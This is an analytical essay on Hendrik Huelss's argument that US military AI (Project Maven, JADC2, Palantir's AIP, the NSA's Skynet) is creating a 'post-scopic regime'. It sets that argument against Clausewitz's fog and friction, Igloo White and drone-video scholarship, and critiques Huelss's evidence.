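# Hendrik Huelss on US military AI, machine vision and the fog of war

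## What Clausewitz wrote about uncertainty, and the later promise to remove it

The fog of war is the uncertainty in which people at war must act. Hendrik Huelss, an assistant professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in *Transcending the fog of war* (*European Journal of International Security*, 2024) that the US military is replacing human sight with machine sensing. In his view, this begins a "post-scopic regime", an order in which seeing is no longer the ultimate basis of knowing, deciding and acting in war. He expects the machines to produce a new "algorithmic fog" through error, opacity and deception, although their promoters promise to lift the old one.

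### Fog and friction

Carl von Clausewitz never wrote the phrase "fog of war", though most people credit him with it. He was a Prussian officer (1780–1831) who fought against Napoleon, and his widow published his unfinished *On War* after his death. The closest he came to the phrase is a sentence in the chapter on military genius (Book I, chapter 3). In J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, he says that three-fourths of the things on which action must be calculated "are hidden more or less in the clouds of great uncertainty". Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation has three quarters of the factors "wrapped in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". The editors of an online *On War* call the 1976 translation the standard one today, though they think Otto Jolles's 1943 translation is more accurate. Huelss quotes the fog wording but dates the translation 1873. Clausewitz's own word was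 *Nebel*, which means fog or mist, as the geographer Derek Gregory shows by printing the German beside the English in *The fog-horn of war*, on his blog Geographical Imaginations.

Clausewitz made little of fog, however. In *On War without the Fog* (2001), the military historian Eugenia Kiesling counted four uses of the word in all of *On War*, two of them about the weather. She argued that friction is the concept that matters in his account.

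Friction is Clausewitz's word for everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he writes in Book I, chapter 7. He compares the commander to a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night, but finds no fresh horses at the last station but one, then hilly country and bad roads, and is finally glad to find any bed at all. An army meets many more such difficulties because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can hold up the rest. The chapter also gives literal fog as an example of bad luck, since it can keep a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. The next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, combines danger, bodily exertion, information and friction in the narrower sense of chapter 7 into one "general friction".

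Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces Clausewitz's term "friction" to a letter he wrote to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before the French beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz saw his mentor Scharnhorst paralysed by constant friction with the opinions of others. By 1812 he had a list of eight sources of friction, including insufficient knowledge of the enemy and uncertainty about one's own strength and position. The list also included the difficulty of keeping an army supplied, which even a perfect picture of the battlefield would not solve.

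### What information does to a commander

Clausewitz thought that learning more often left a commander less certain. A plan rests on many premises, and news that one of them was wrong is seldom enough to overturn it, so the commander keeps the plan but now hesitates. Because news arrives gradually while he is under pressure to act, the next correction comes before he has decided what to make of the last. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that the enemy will come by the northern road. A true report of troops in the south adds to his knowledge but could lower his confidence to 50 percent.

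In his chapter on information (Book I, chapter 6), Clausewitz writes that much of what armies learn in war is contradictory, even more is false, and most is doubtful. Part of his explanation is that frightened people exaggerate and their listeners believe bad news more readily than good. He considers an officer lucky when reports contradict each other, because the contradiction makes him check them. The officer is in much worse trouble when one false report confirms another and adds detail, so that the picture seems complete and he has to act.

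Clausewitz's remedy is for the commander to hold to his first conviction like a rock in the surf, even when what he sees in person seems to contradict it. He writes that sense impressions are stronger than the results of reflection, so even the man who made the plan will often think he has made a mistake once he sees the field. Clausewitz expects the first conviction to prove right in the end. The advice is risky, because a commander will also hold to a first conviction that is false, but it shows that Clausewitz was far from believing that seeing the field removes uncertainty.

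The enemy also creates uncertainty by reacting. In Book II, chapter 2, Clausewitz argues that this reciprocal action by its nature works against any regular plan, since each measure a commander takes affects an opponent whose individual response no theory can predict. Even a complete survey of the battlefield cannot include a decision the enemy has not yet made. Chance interferes with plans too.

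The same chapter has Clausewitz's other well-known image of fog, which distorts things rather than hiding them as the fog in Book I does. Commanders must plan in "a mere twilight", he writes, which like fog or moonshine often makes things look larger and stranger than they are. In the lower ranks the field is narrower, and the data are more distinct and "mostly also contained in the actually visible". The difficulty grows with rank and is greatest for the commander-in-chief, because so much of what he must judge is courage, motive and will, which nobody can see.

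Clausewitz therefore discusses *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. Earlier teachers of the art of war used the term literally, for the ability to judge time and distance by eye, which mattered most when cavalry decided battles. Clausewitz says it more often means the "mental eye" than the physical one. He defines it as the quick discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study.

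Clausewitz drew up no typology of uncertainty, but his points sort into three kinds, and they are worth keeping apart because sensors do not help equally with all of them:

- facts not seen, such as a column behind a hill
- reports that are false or contradictory
- what the enemy and chance will do next

A better sensor directly addresses the problem of unseen facts. It may help with bad reports by giving staff officers something to check them against, although it also adds another source of reports. It helps predict the enemy's next move only to the extent that present positions reveal future intentions.

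### The promise of the 1990s

In the 1990s a number of American officers and analysts came to think that technology could remove most of this uncertainty. One of the most prominent was Admiral William Owens, who commanded the US Sixth Fleet during the 1991 Gulf War and then served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, edited by Libicki and Johnson (1995), and later wrote the book *Lifting the Fog of War* with Edward Offley.

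Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, reviewed that book and set out its programme for using technology to make the battlefield "transparent". Commanders on high-bandwidth networks would follow their own troops and the enemy's in real time, the separate services would share new command systems, and smarter weapons would act on what the network showed. According to Aviation Week's *Fiber Revolution*, Owens also thought that fibre-optic cable might be the key to what he called "dominant battlefield awareness", and might let the military buy fewer satellites. Others promised more, and Watts quotes both the hope that American commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield" and a Washington policy centre's forecast of information with "near-perfect clarity and accuracy", available in minutes or seconds and denied entirely to the enemy.

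Owens was largely right about locating forces, and some of the best evidence for him comes from Watts, who thought the larger promise was false. In late January 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered the attacks that led to the Battle of Khafji, assuming that his troops could move safely at night. On the night of 30 January a US aircraft with JSTARS, a radar system for finding vehicles on the ground from the air, detected at least two Iraqi brigades on the roads of eastern Kuwait. Coalition aircraft stopped both before they reached the Saudi border. Conditions were favourable, since large units were moving along roads and the coalition controlled the air, flying over 68,000 armed sorties during the war against appreciably fewer than 1,000 by the Iraqis. Still, the radar had turned two brigades from a matter for guesswork into something "actually visible", in Clausewitz's terms, to senior commanders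 as well as to the men on the spot.

Barry Watts had flown fighters over North Vietnam in 1967–68 and later worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey. He first published his paper in 1996, and its thesis is that friction is a structural feature of combat, which better equipment can shift but not abolish. He extends Clausewitz's scattered remarks into a list of eight sources:

1. danger
2. physical exertion
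3. uncertain and imperfect information
4. resistance within one's own forces
5. chance
6. physical and political limits on the use of force
7. the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy
8. mismatches between ends and means

Sensors and networks affect some of these but barely affect others. Watts then looks for friction on the winning side of the 1991 Gulf War, where there should have been the least of it.

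He finds many examples in the 1991 Gulf War. On the second and third nights of the air war, low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth bombers to fail or abort, and on 25 February bad weather forced the cancellation of every F-117 sortie. Iraqi guns and missiles forced other aircraft up to medium altitude, and pilots dropping unguided bombs from well above 10,000 feet were less accurate. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, General Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, did not know where his own leading units were.

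Owens has a fair answer to much of this. Cloud is an engineering problem, and so is a general not knowing where his tanks are. The coalition of 1991 lacked the network Owens wanted to build. Two of Watts's other cases are harder to answer this way.

One example is the Iraqi nuclear programme. After Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq gave up the plutonium route, which needed large fixed reactors, and turned to enriching uranium by three methods in parallel. It dispersed the work, deceived international inspectors and built decoy sites. In the final days of the 1991 war, the coalition had still not identified half of the locations. It had laser-guided bombs, but its crews did not know where to aim them. The coalition lacked these facts because Iraq had learned from the Osirak raid what its opponents could find and hit.

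The other is the escape of the Republican Guard, the Iraqi force that Schwarzkopf most wanted to destroy. The Marines in the east planned to reach Kuwait City in three days, while the corps swinging round from the west to destroy the Guard planned to take seven to ten. Key coalition commanders also believed that the Iraqis would stand and fight, but on the night of 25 February the Iraqis began a general withdrawal. Enough of the Guard got away to menace Kuwait again in October 1994, when the United States had to send troops back. Better tracking would have shown the retreat sooner, but commanders still would not have known beforehand that the order was coming.

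Watts goes further in his argument about surprise attack, because there the facts were available. Before Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic traffic, and Washington also had good reporting from its Tokyo embassy. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 study Watts follows, concluded that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. But it lacked the date, the list of targets and, most important in her view, a correct estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were.

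Schrage's objection to Owens is that people with the same data can still disagree about what to do. Currency traders, for example, see nearly the same data at the same moment, yet for every buyer there is a seller. He thought the sharpest disputes in Owens's own account of the Gulf and Kosovo wars were also between people who read excellent data differently. His strongest example is the accident of 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board, in airspace that an American radar aircraft was monitoring. The pilots had found the helicopters, but the identification transponders apparently did not work, an experienced pilot mistook the helicopters for something else, and the radar crew had seldom trained as a team. Scott Snook, the army officer who reconstructed the shootdown, found no catastrophic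 equipment failure and nobody obvious to blame.

These objections did not end the programme. In April 2003 Herbert McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel, was still arguing against it in *Crack in the Foundation*. He called the belief that information technology would lift the fog of war an "unfounded assumption" beneath much of the Pentagon's plan for its future forces (McMaster, 2003). Two decades later, van der Hoeven (2024) recalled the same hope in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator* and remarked that disinformation had grown along with information.

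Watts is less convincing on whether friction had at least diminished. He compares the 1991 Gulf War with the German conquest of France in May 1940. On the morning of 13 May 1940, hours before German armour crossed the Meuse around Sedan, French commanders still expected the main attack in central Belgium. In 1991 the Iraqis failed to notice two whole corps moving hundreds of miles to the west. The Germans then let some 338,000 Allied troops escape at Dunkirk, and the coalition let much of the Republican Guard escape. Watts suggests that the gap in friction between winner and loser was about the same in both years. But he admits that he has no common scale to measure it on, only rough indicators such as how quickly each side could decide and how many workable options it had left. He also picked two campaigns with similarly lopsided results, so it is not very surprising that they look alike.

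More usefully, he suggests that the total amount of friction may not matter much. A commander needs less friction than the enemy has, and technology can provide that even if plenty remains on both sides. Khafji fits this well. The coalition kept losing strikes to the weather and misjudging Iraqi intentions for another month, but after that night the Iraqi army could no longer count on moving in the dark.

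## How armies came to see by instrument and by algorithm

Admiral Owens's programme came late in a long effort to help commanders see more of the battlefield. Huelss relies mainly on Antoine Bousquet for the history of that effort. Bousquet's *The Eye of War* (2018) runs from the Renaissance to the drone and covers both how to detect an enemy and how to avoid detection.

### From the telescope to radar

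Bousquet starts with linear perspective, the Renaissance method of projecting a scene onto a flat surface along straight lines that meet at the eye. The same geometry lets a gunner or surveyor calculate distances from angles and map what he sees. A telescope lets him do this from further away, but he still needs a clear line of sight, so a hill can hide troops from him. Aerial photography largely solved this problem, and it produced pictures that other people could study later and compare with earlier ones.

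Radar replaced the optical picture with marks on a screen that stand for aircraft. A transmitter sends out a radio pulse, the delay before the echo returns gives an object's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. This works at night and through cloud. Bousquet counts radar as part of the "martial gaze", which he defines as "the entire range of sensorial capabilities relevant to the conduct of war". In his account, sensing has become ever more closely tied to weapons, a result that Birkbeck's *New Book News* summarises as "to see is to destroy".

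If that is even roughly true, armies have good reason to hide, and they responded to each new instrument with a new way of hiding from it. Drab uniforms made soldiers harder to pick out at a distance. Aerial photographs also showed shadows and wheel tracks, so in the First World War armies spread nets over their guns and built dummy positions. Nets and paint did not hide anything from radar. In July 1943 British bombers over Hamburg dropped clouds of aluminium strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The designers of the F-117 later shaped its surfaces to reflect radar pulses away from the receiver.

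Bousquet writes that camouflage has increasingly become "an exercise in signature management". A target's signature is everything about it that enemy sensors might detect, including its outline, heat, radar echo and radio transmissions. A good net may hide a tank from a man with binoculars, but the tank may still stand out in a thermal camera because its engine is warm. If the crew lets the engine cool, their radio can still reveal their position. Drone Wars' *Book review* (2020) adds the case of the "little green men", soldiers who operate on the border between military and civilian life. They may be in plain view but conceal whose soldiers they are.

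### Igloo White

In 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in South Vietnam until 1968, admitted there was some truth in calling them a "giant without eyes". *When Looks Can Kill* (Feuer 2019) quotes him predicting battlefields under 24-hour real-time or near-real-time surveillance. The US Air Force was already trying this in southern Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads, tracks and rivers North Vietnam used to supply its war in the South. Jungle covered much of the Trail, and trucks moved along it mostly at night.

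The idea matured in the summer of 1966, when a group of university scientists known as the Jasons studied the bombing of North Vietnam for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. They told him that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's operations in the South, and proposed a barrier of mines and sensors instead. They also warned that the enemy would learn to trick the sensors, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005). The part of the barrier that went into service in Laos in late 1967 became known as Igloo White.

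According to *Igloo White* (Correll, 2004), aircraft planted some 20,000 sensors, most of them acoustic or seismic. One acoustic type came down on a camouflaged parachute and hung in the trees with its microphone on. The most common seismic type, 31 inches long, buried its nose in the soil and picked up vibrations from passing trucks or people. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the landing. The signals were too weak to reach the base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM 360/65 computers at the base stored the activations and matched them to the recorded position of each sensor.

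A single activation showed only that something had made a noise or shaken the ground, but a series along a road gave a direction and a speed. If a convoy set off one string of sensors at 21:00 and another, two kilometres on, at 21:06, it was travelling at 20 kilometres an hour and would reach a ford five kilometres further at 21:21. In early 1969, as Nalty describes, analysts began sending such predictions to an airborne command post, which converted them into coordinates for a radio navigation system. F-4 fighter-bombers flew to the point in single file at the predicted time and saturated it with bomblets.

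Nobody in this chain had to see a truck, as Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, told reporters in 1971. He explained that the aircraft used weapons that covered an area because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". But pilots and forward air controllers still produced more information about the Trail than any other source, and crews of the AC-130 gunship, the most effective aircraft against trucks, mostly found their own targets with onboard infrared and low-light cameras.

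The sensors worked well in some conditions. In a trial in December 1967 they located truck convoys precisely enough for successful air attacks, and in early 1968 they helped the Marines defend their base at Khe Sanh. But wind, thunder, rain and frogs also set them off. A device for detecting the ignition systems of petrol engines also responded to lightning. The chief of targeting at Nakhon Phanom recalled that voices on a tape might come from enemy soldiers or from radio interference by the Saigon police.

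The North Vietnamese added false signals. Correll reports that they drove animals along the Trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, because one type of sensor detected people by chemicals in their sweat and urine. They believed they could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run. Once they knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy them, avoid them or play them recordings of trucks. To deceive aircrews, they built truck parks full of wooden and canvas vehicles, and put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that a hit produced a convincing fire. Igloo White gave the Americans reports of traffic they could not see, but those reports might be false, and silence could mean an empty road, a flat battery or a convoy on another road.

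Seventh Air Force, which controlled the strikes, reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a Senate subcommittee pointed out that the last figure greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed the roads at dawn during the 1969–70 season, and the pictures from the first six weeks confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The photographs could have missed others, because crews often reported inaccurate positions and the North Vietnamese had time to drag wrecks into the jungle.

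The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, and Correll thinks the critics may have gone too far. But Nalty puts imports at under 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 hits in one dry season unless many damaged trucks went back on the road. The published totals also do not separate the trucks that sensors found from the rest, so they do not show how well Igloo White itself worked.

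Analysts nevertheless built further figures on these counts. They counted each truck destroyed in the first campaign as 2.09 tons of lost supplies. They estimated 20,723 dead by combining an assumed death rate among infiltrating troops with the casualties that each type of bomb should have caused among truck drivers, gunners and cargo handlers. No friendly patrol could go in to count the dead. Nalty calls the method "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics".

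In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks that had come all the way down the Trail undetected. That May C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at Pacific Air Forces headquarters, told his commander that their estimates had been wrong. He blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Pacific Air Forces' *Project CHECO Southeast Asia Report* still judged the system an effective real-time source of targets. Both judgements can be right, because the sensors could find trucks, but only on roads where they had been placed. Nalty concludes that the air campaign only inconvenienced the enemy. The surveillance equipment alone had cost $1.68 billion, and running costs added about $200 million a year.

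### Drone video and the scopic regime

With drones, armies went back to watching images. A Predator over Afghanistan sent its crew in Nevada 30 frames of video a second, and soldiers, commanders, lawyers and analysts elsewhere could follow the same mission through video, voice and chat rooms. Scholars who study drones have asked what this video leads its viewers to believe. They use "scopic regime" to mean the practices, devices and beliefs that determine what counts as seeing something and what people think seeing it proves.

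The film theorist Christian Metz introduced the term "scopic regime" to distinguish how cinema shows the world from how theatre does. Gregory (2011), in *From a View to a Kill*, applies it to drone warfare, using it to mean a way of seeing that people learn and share, as opposed to the biological capacity for sight. Two people with equally good eyesight may look at the same grainy figure carrying something long, and one may have learned to see a farmer with a tool and the other a fighter with a rifle.

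Grayson and Mawdsley (2018), in *Scopic regimes and the visual turn in International Relations*, argue that disputes over the legality of drone strikes partly concern whom we see and what counts as being seen. Following the historian Martin Jay, they trace the authority of drone images to older Western habits of looking. One of these, Cartesian perspectivalism, treats the ideal viewer as a detached eye surveying measurable space from a single fixed point, as in Renaissance perspective painting. Drone video seems to offer that position, along with the claim that one could in principle see everything. Grayson and Mawdsley find that even United Nations efforts to expose drone strikes failed to undermine this claim, because they responded with more high-technology imagery. In a shorter version for E-International Relations, they borrow the anthropologist Allen Feldman's definition of a scopic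 regime, which stresses how practices establish the "credibility of visual acts and objects".

Gregory makes the most specific claim about judgement. He argues that when a crew supports troops on the ground, live video makes it feel close to those troops, and that this intimacy "consistently privileges the view of the hunter-killer". On his account, the crew shares the soldiers' fears and comes to the people around them already looking for a threat. He thinks both critics and defenders miss this. Critics often say that distance turns killing into a video game, while defenders say that live video allows more careful strikes. Maurer argues in *Visual power* that the drone's way of seeing turns violence into a form of man-hunting, a term she takes from the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. These interpretations of images and military practice do not establish how often crews would have judged better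 without video, but they give good reason to doubt that a clearer picture corrects a viewer's expectations by itself.

In *The Vision Machine* (1988), the French theorist Paul Virilio used "sightless vision" to describe cameras connected to computers that would interpret the images, so that no person would need to look at them. Igloo White had found targets without using images, but Virilio imagined machines that would analyse them.

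By 2011 the Air Force had a practical reason to want such machines. The Predator's camera covered so little ground that observers compared zooming in to looking through a soda straw. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras meant to cover a much wider area, was to send 12 video feeds from one aircraft in 2011 and 65 by 2012. Officers were already worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Gregory puts the archive at 400,000 hours, or more than 43 billion frames at 30 frames a second. Keeping one drone patrol going took 185 people, including 34 who only analysed video.

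### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply computer vision to drone video. Computer vision software finds and labels objects in images, usually with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, wanted the software to detect, classify and track objects so that nobody had to "stare at a video screen for 11 hours at a time".

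To build such a system, people first go through thousands of frames, draw a box round each object of interest and give it a class, such as "truck" or "person". During training, the network proposes boxes and classes for these frames, and the training program measures how far they are from the human labels and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can label frames that nobody has marked. How well it does so depends on how closely the new frames resemble the training frames. A network trained on trucks in desert footage may do badly with trucks under trees or snow, and it has no label for a type of vehicle outside its list of classes.

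The detector receives each frame as a grid of numbers giving the colour or brightness of each pixel. The network converts these into measures of edges, textures and larger shapes, which it uses to compute many candidate boxes. Each box has coordinates and a confidence score for each class of object, typically between 0 and 1. Several boxes usually fall on the same object, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and discards those that overlap it heavily. It may also link boxes from frame to frame to follow a moving object. A score of 0.9 for "truck" can be read as a 90 percent chance that the object is a truck only if someone has checked that about nine in ten boxes with that score contain one, in footage like that of the mission.

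The software then hides every box whose score falls below a threshold that someone has to set. Suppose a stretch of video contains 100 trucks. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector might mark 90 of them, along with 60 things that are not trucks. Raising it to 0.8 might cut the false alarms to 10, but the detector would mark only 70 trucks. No threshold eliminates both missed trucks and false alarms unless the scores separate trucks perfectly from everything else. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. An analyst searching for a missile launcher may accept many false alarms, but the same false alarms could be disastrous if a box led directly to a strike.

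The volume of video makes the problem worse. Even at one false box in every thousand frames, a single feed at 30 frames a second would produce about 108 false boxes an hour. Linking boxes across frames removes some of them, such as a box around a rock that looks like a truck only briefly, but it doesn't help if the rock looks like a truck from every angle the drone films.

Maven shows the analyst video with coloured boxes and labels drawn on it, or a list of detections to check. An analyst who doubts a box can look at the object inside it, which is an advantage over Igloo White, where there was no picture to go back to. A truck that the system misses is harder to catch, because it has no box around it and the system is meant to save people from watching the footage.

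Google supplied the project with machine-learning software for analysing the footage, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. When this became public in the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to get out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

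Several firms carried on the work. Clarifai, a New York start-up, had been developing image recognition for Maven at the same time as Google. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, won its own Maven contract. Its main software product, Lattice, combines data from many sensors in one display. Palantir took on the platform that combines detections with other intelligence and presents them to the user, and its software became the core of the Maven Smart System.

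## Huelss's argument that a post-scopic regime is emerging

Huelss's main case is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the US armed services through one network. Project Maven is only one illustration.

### From observing to sensing

Huelss starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making in combat by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it may do, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then looks again. If he completes the loop faster than his opponent, the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. In Huelss's account, observation meant human seeing for thousands of years, with the naked eye or through an instrument, and people knew what they had seen and decided and acted on that.

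The Pentagon presented JADC2 to the public in March 2022 in its *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy*. JADC2 has three functions. "Sense" means collecting data from every source and combining it. "Make sense" means analysing the data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy will do. "Act" means making decisions and passing them on. Huelss reads this as the OODA loop reduced from four stages to three, with machines doing most of the first two. The strategy supports his point about machines, as it calls for "automatic machine-to-machine transactions" to extract and process data directly from the sensors, and for AI to speed up the commander's decisions.

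If software both collects the data and interprets it, the commander gets a finished assessment instead of a view of the battlefield. The commander may read that assessment on a screen, but it need not be based on anything a person saw. Huelss thinks this weakens human control. Diplomats and campaigners at the United Nations have argued for years over what "meaningful human control" of weapons requires. For Huelss, people must at least deliberate both when they interpret the data and when they decide. An operator who depends on the machine's output keeps only "an abstract option to control actions". Huelss imagines that this development could eventually lead to a single machine agent that runs the whole loop in seconds.

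Huelss calls the order that would result a "post-scopic regime", and it would also change why people believe claims about the enemy. Such claims used to be credible because someone had seen what they described or could produce a picture of it, but under the new regime they would be credible because people assume that the machine outperforms humans. Huelss grants that human vision will still play a role, and writes only that "we might now enter" such an era.

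JADC2 is an awkward main case because it was still mostly a plan in 2022. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022), the Pentagon was promoting it as "more of a philosophy than a technology". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy* (2022) found little in the document about how the services would make it work. The ambition is clearer in USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), where defence officials argue that leaders in future conflicts may have to decide within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process takes several days. In July 2024 an article from the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press (2024), still called JADC2 the "current effort" to modernise command and control. Huelss himself notes that information about it is limited. Although these documents are fair evidence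 of the Pentagon's aims, they do little to show that soldiers have stopped relying on sight.

### Three senses of de-visualisation

Huelss calls the process that leads to the new regime "de-visualisation", a word he uses in three senses. One is that people look less. His example is Maven, which was meant to spare analysts hours of watching drone video.

Another is selective "non-seeing", in which the software leaves things out before anyone looks at the result. Anduril advertised its Lattice display as giving operators "decision points – not noise", and someone or something has to decide what counts as noise. Huelss's most recent example is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), presented in April 2023, which puts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, into a military command display. In Palantir's demonstration video, an operator types questions, and the software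 answers them and recommends actions for the operator to choose from. Huelss objects that such a tidy picture gives the operator no basis for doubting it. He also thinks that people could tell combatants from civilians more safely in a slower process. However, the video is a sales demonstration and does not show how any soldier used AIP.

The word also covers deliberate attacks on machine vision. Huelss's examples include a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern makes a neural network label it as whatever other object the researchers choose. He contrasts this with camouflage, which hides real objects, because an attacker can make the machine detect objects that do not exist. But the aluminium strips over Hamburg and the wooden trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail also created false targets. Attacks on machine vision are also doubtful evidence for a post-scopic regime, because armies have a reason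 to keep people looking if a sticker can fool the software but not a person.

### Skynet

Huelss's most detailed case is Skynet, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Skynet searched Pakistani phone records, not camera images, for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about it, and the news site The Intercept published them in May 2015.

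The NSA worked from metadata, which includes when a phone made a call and which cell tower it used, but not what anyone said. The slides show the results as a map, with coloured lines, dots and arrows for journeys and stops. Huelss argues that this map makes radio signals visible and interprets them at the same time. It reduces people's untidy lives to simple shapes that look objective, although somebody has already decided which patterns are suspicious.

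Huelss is less reliable on the method. He describes Skynet as an attempt to develop deep neural networks to find patterns or anomalies by unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled examples. The slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), dated 5 June 2012, describe a different technique. The analysts had seven phones they believed belonged to couriers, and 80 measures of each phone's behaviour. Their first detector averaged the couriers' measures and looked for other phones close to that average, but it did badly on a realistic sample of Pakistani phones.

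The analysts then used a random forest, a supervised learning method that builds many decision trees and combines their results into a score. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a phone used more than 20 cell towers. The analysts trained the program on six of the couriers' phones and a large random sample of other Pakistani phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people, and checked whether it could find the seventh courier's phone. They repeated this with each courier's phone left out in turn. They also used clustering, an unsupervised technique, but only to see whether the couriers' phones resembled one another.

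The mistake affects the argument. *Governing others* (Aradau and Blanke 2017), which Huelss cites on Skynet, argues that security agencies now define the "other" as an anomaly in the data rather than as an enemy. But Skynet's random forest looked for phones that behaved like those of people whom analysts had already labelled as enemies. The process still relied on human judgement, because analysts labelled the seven examples it started from, and any error in those labels could affect the score of every other phone.

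The forest scored about 55 million phones. The table of results, which is clearest in the ACLU's *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, gives the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent phones the program would flag, at a threshold that misses half of the couriers. Multiplying each rate by 55 million gives the number of innocent phones flagged:

| Training data | False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
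|---|---|---|---|
| Seven couriers' phones | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| The same, plus numbers from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Even the lower rate gives a poor list of suspects, because couriers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. The program would flag about 4,450 phones, of which 50, or about one in 90, would belong to couriers. At the higher rate, it would be about one in 2,000. Even allowing for people who own two phones, thousands of innocent people would be on the list at either rate.

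The lower false-alarm rate is also shaky, because it comes from a test on 100,000 phones and so rests on only about eight false alarms. The miss rate rests on very few known couriers. To get the extra training data, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns, so they selected the new examples partly by the behaviour the program was supposed to discover. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group said that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data and validation were inadequate.

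None of this shows that the NSA treated every flagged phone as a target. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives a figure of 99,000 false positives, but notes that outsiders do not know whether the agency refined or discarded the method. The slides describe the findings as preliminary. A second set, The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists the courier models as one analysis among many and includes a separate triage stage.

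The best-known result concerns Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. Huelss reports that Zaidan had the most suspicious profile, but according to the slide, the phone was only "PROB" (apparently "probably") his and had the highest score only among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives a terrorist watch list number for him. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) infers from the number that the government had listed him before Skynet scored him. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member, and the slides contain no evidence for the label. The Committee to Protect Journalists responded in CPJ (2015) that treating a reporter's legitimate work as evidence of terrorism could discourage journalists from doing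 it.

Zaidan's phone may have moved like a courier's, because his work took him to some of the same people. An agent following him through Peshawar would have seen much the same thing, so it's hard to blame the error on a lack of human sight. His job explains the pattern, and the analysts still used him to show off the detector even though the slide includes the words "works for Al Jazeera". The case does help Huelss in another way, because a high score and a watch-list entry seemed to support each other. Clausewitz thought false reports were most dangerous when they did this.

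### How much of this is new

Huelss writes that the logics of seeing and knowing in war "have remained stable for centuries". That claim is hard to reconcile with radar, which he mentions himself, and even harder to reconcile with Igloo White, whose crews bombed trucks without seeing them. If a post-scopic regime is one in which people can know, decide and act without seeing, the Igloo White strikes were already post-scopic. Analysing phone records for patterns is an even older practice. Aradau and Blanke cite an NSA history of traffic analysis, the study of who communicates with whom, that starts with the First World War. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point about computerised warfare in general, saying that militaries laid the foundations before the digital computer existed and that computing has arguably only accelerated their existing preferences.

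Maven and Skynet still differ from these older systems because software has taken over part of the work of deciding what a thing is. A radar operator had to judge whether an echo was a bomber, and Igloo White's analysts had to judge whether a series of activations was a convoy. Maven's software proposes the label "truck", and Skynet's model scored how much a phone's owner resembled a courier. Huelss can use this difference to defend a narrower claim than the end of a regime that lasted for thousands of years.

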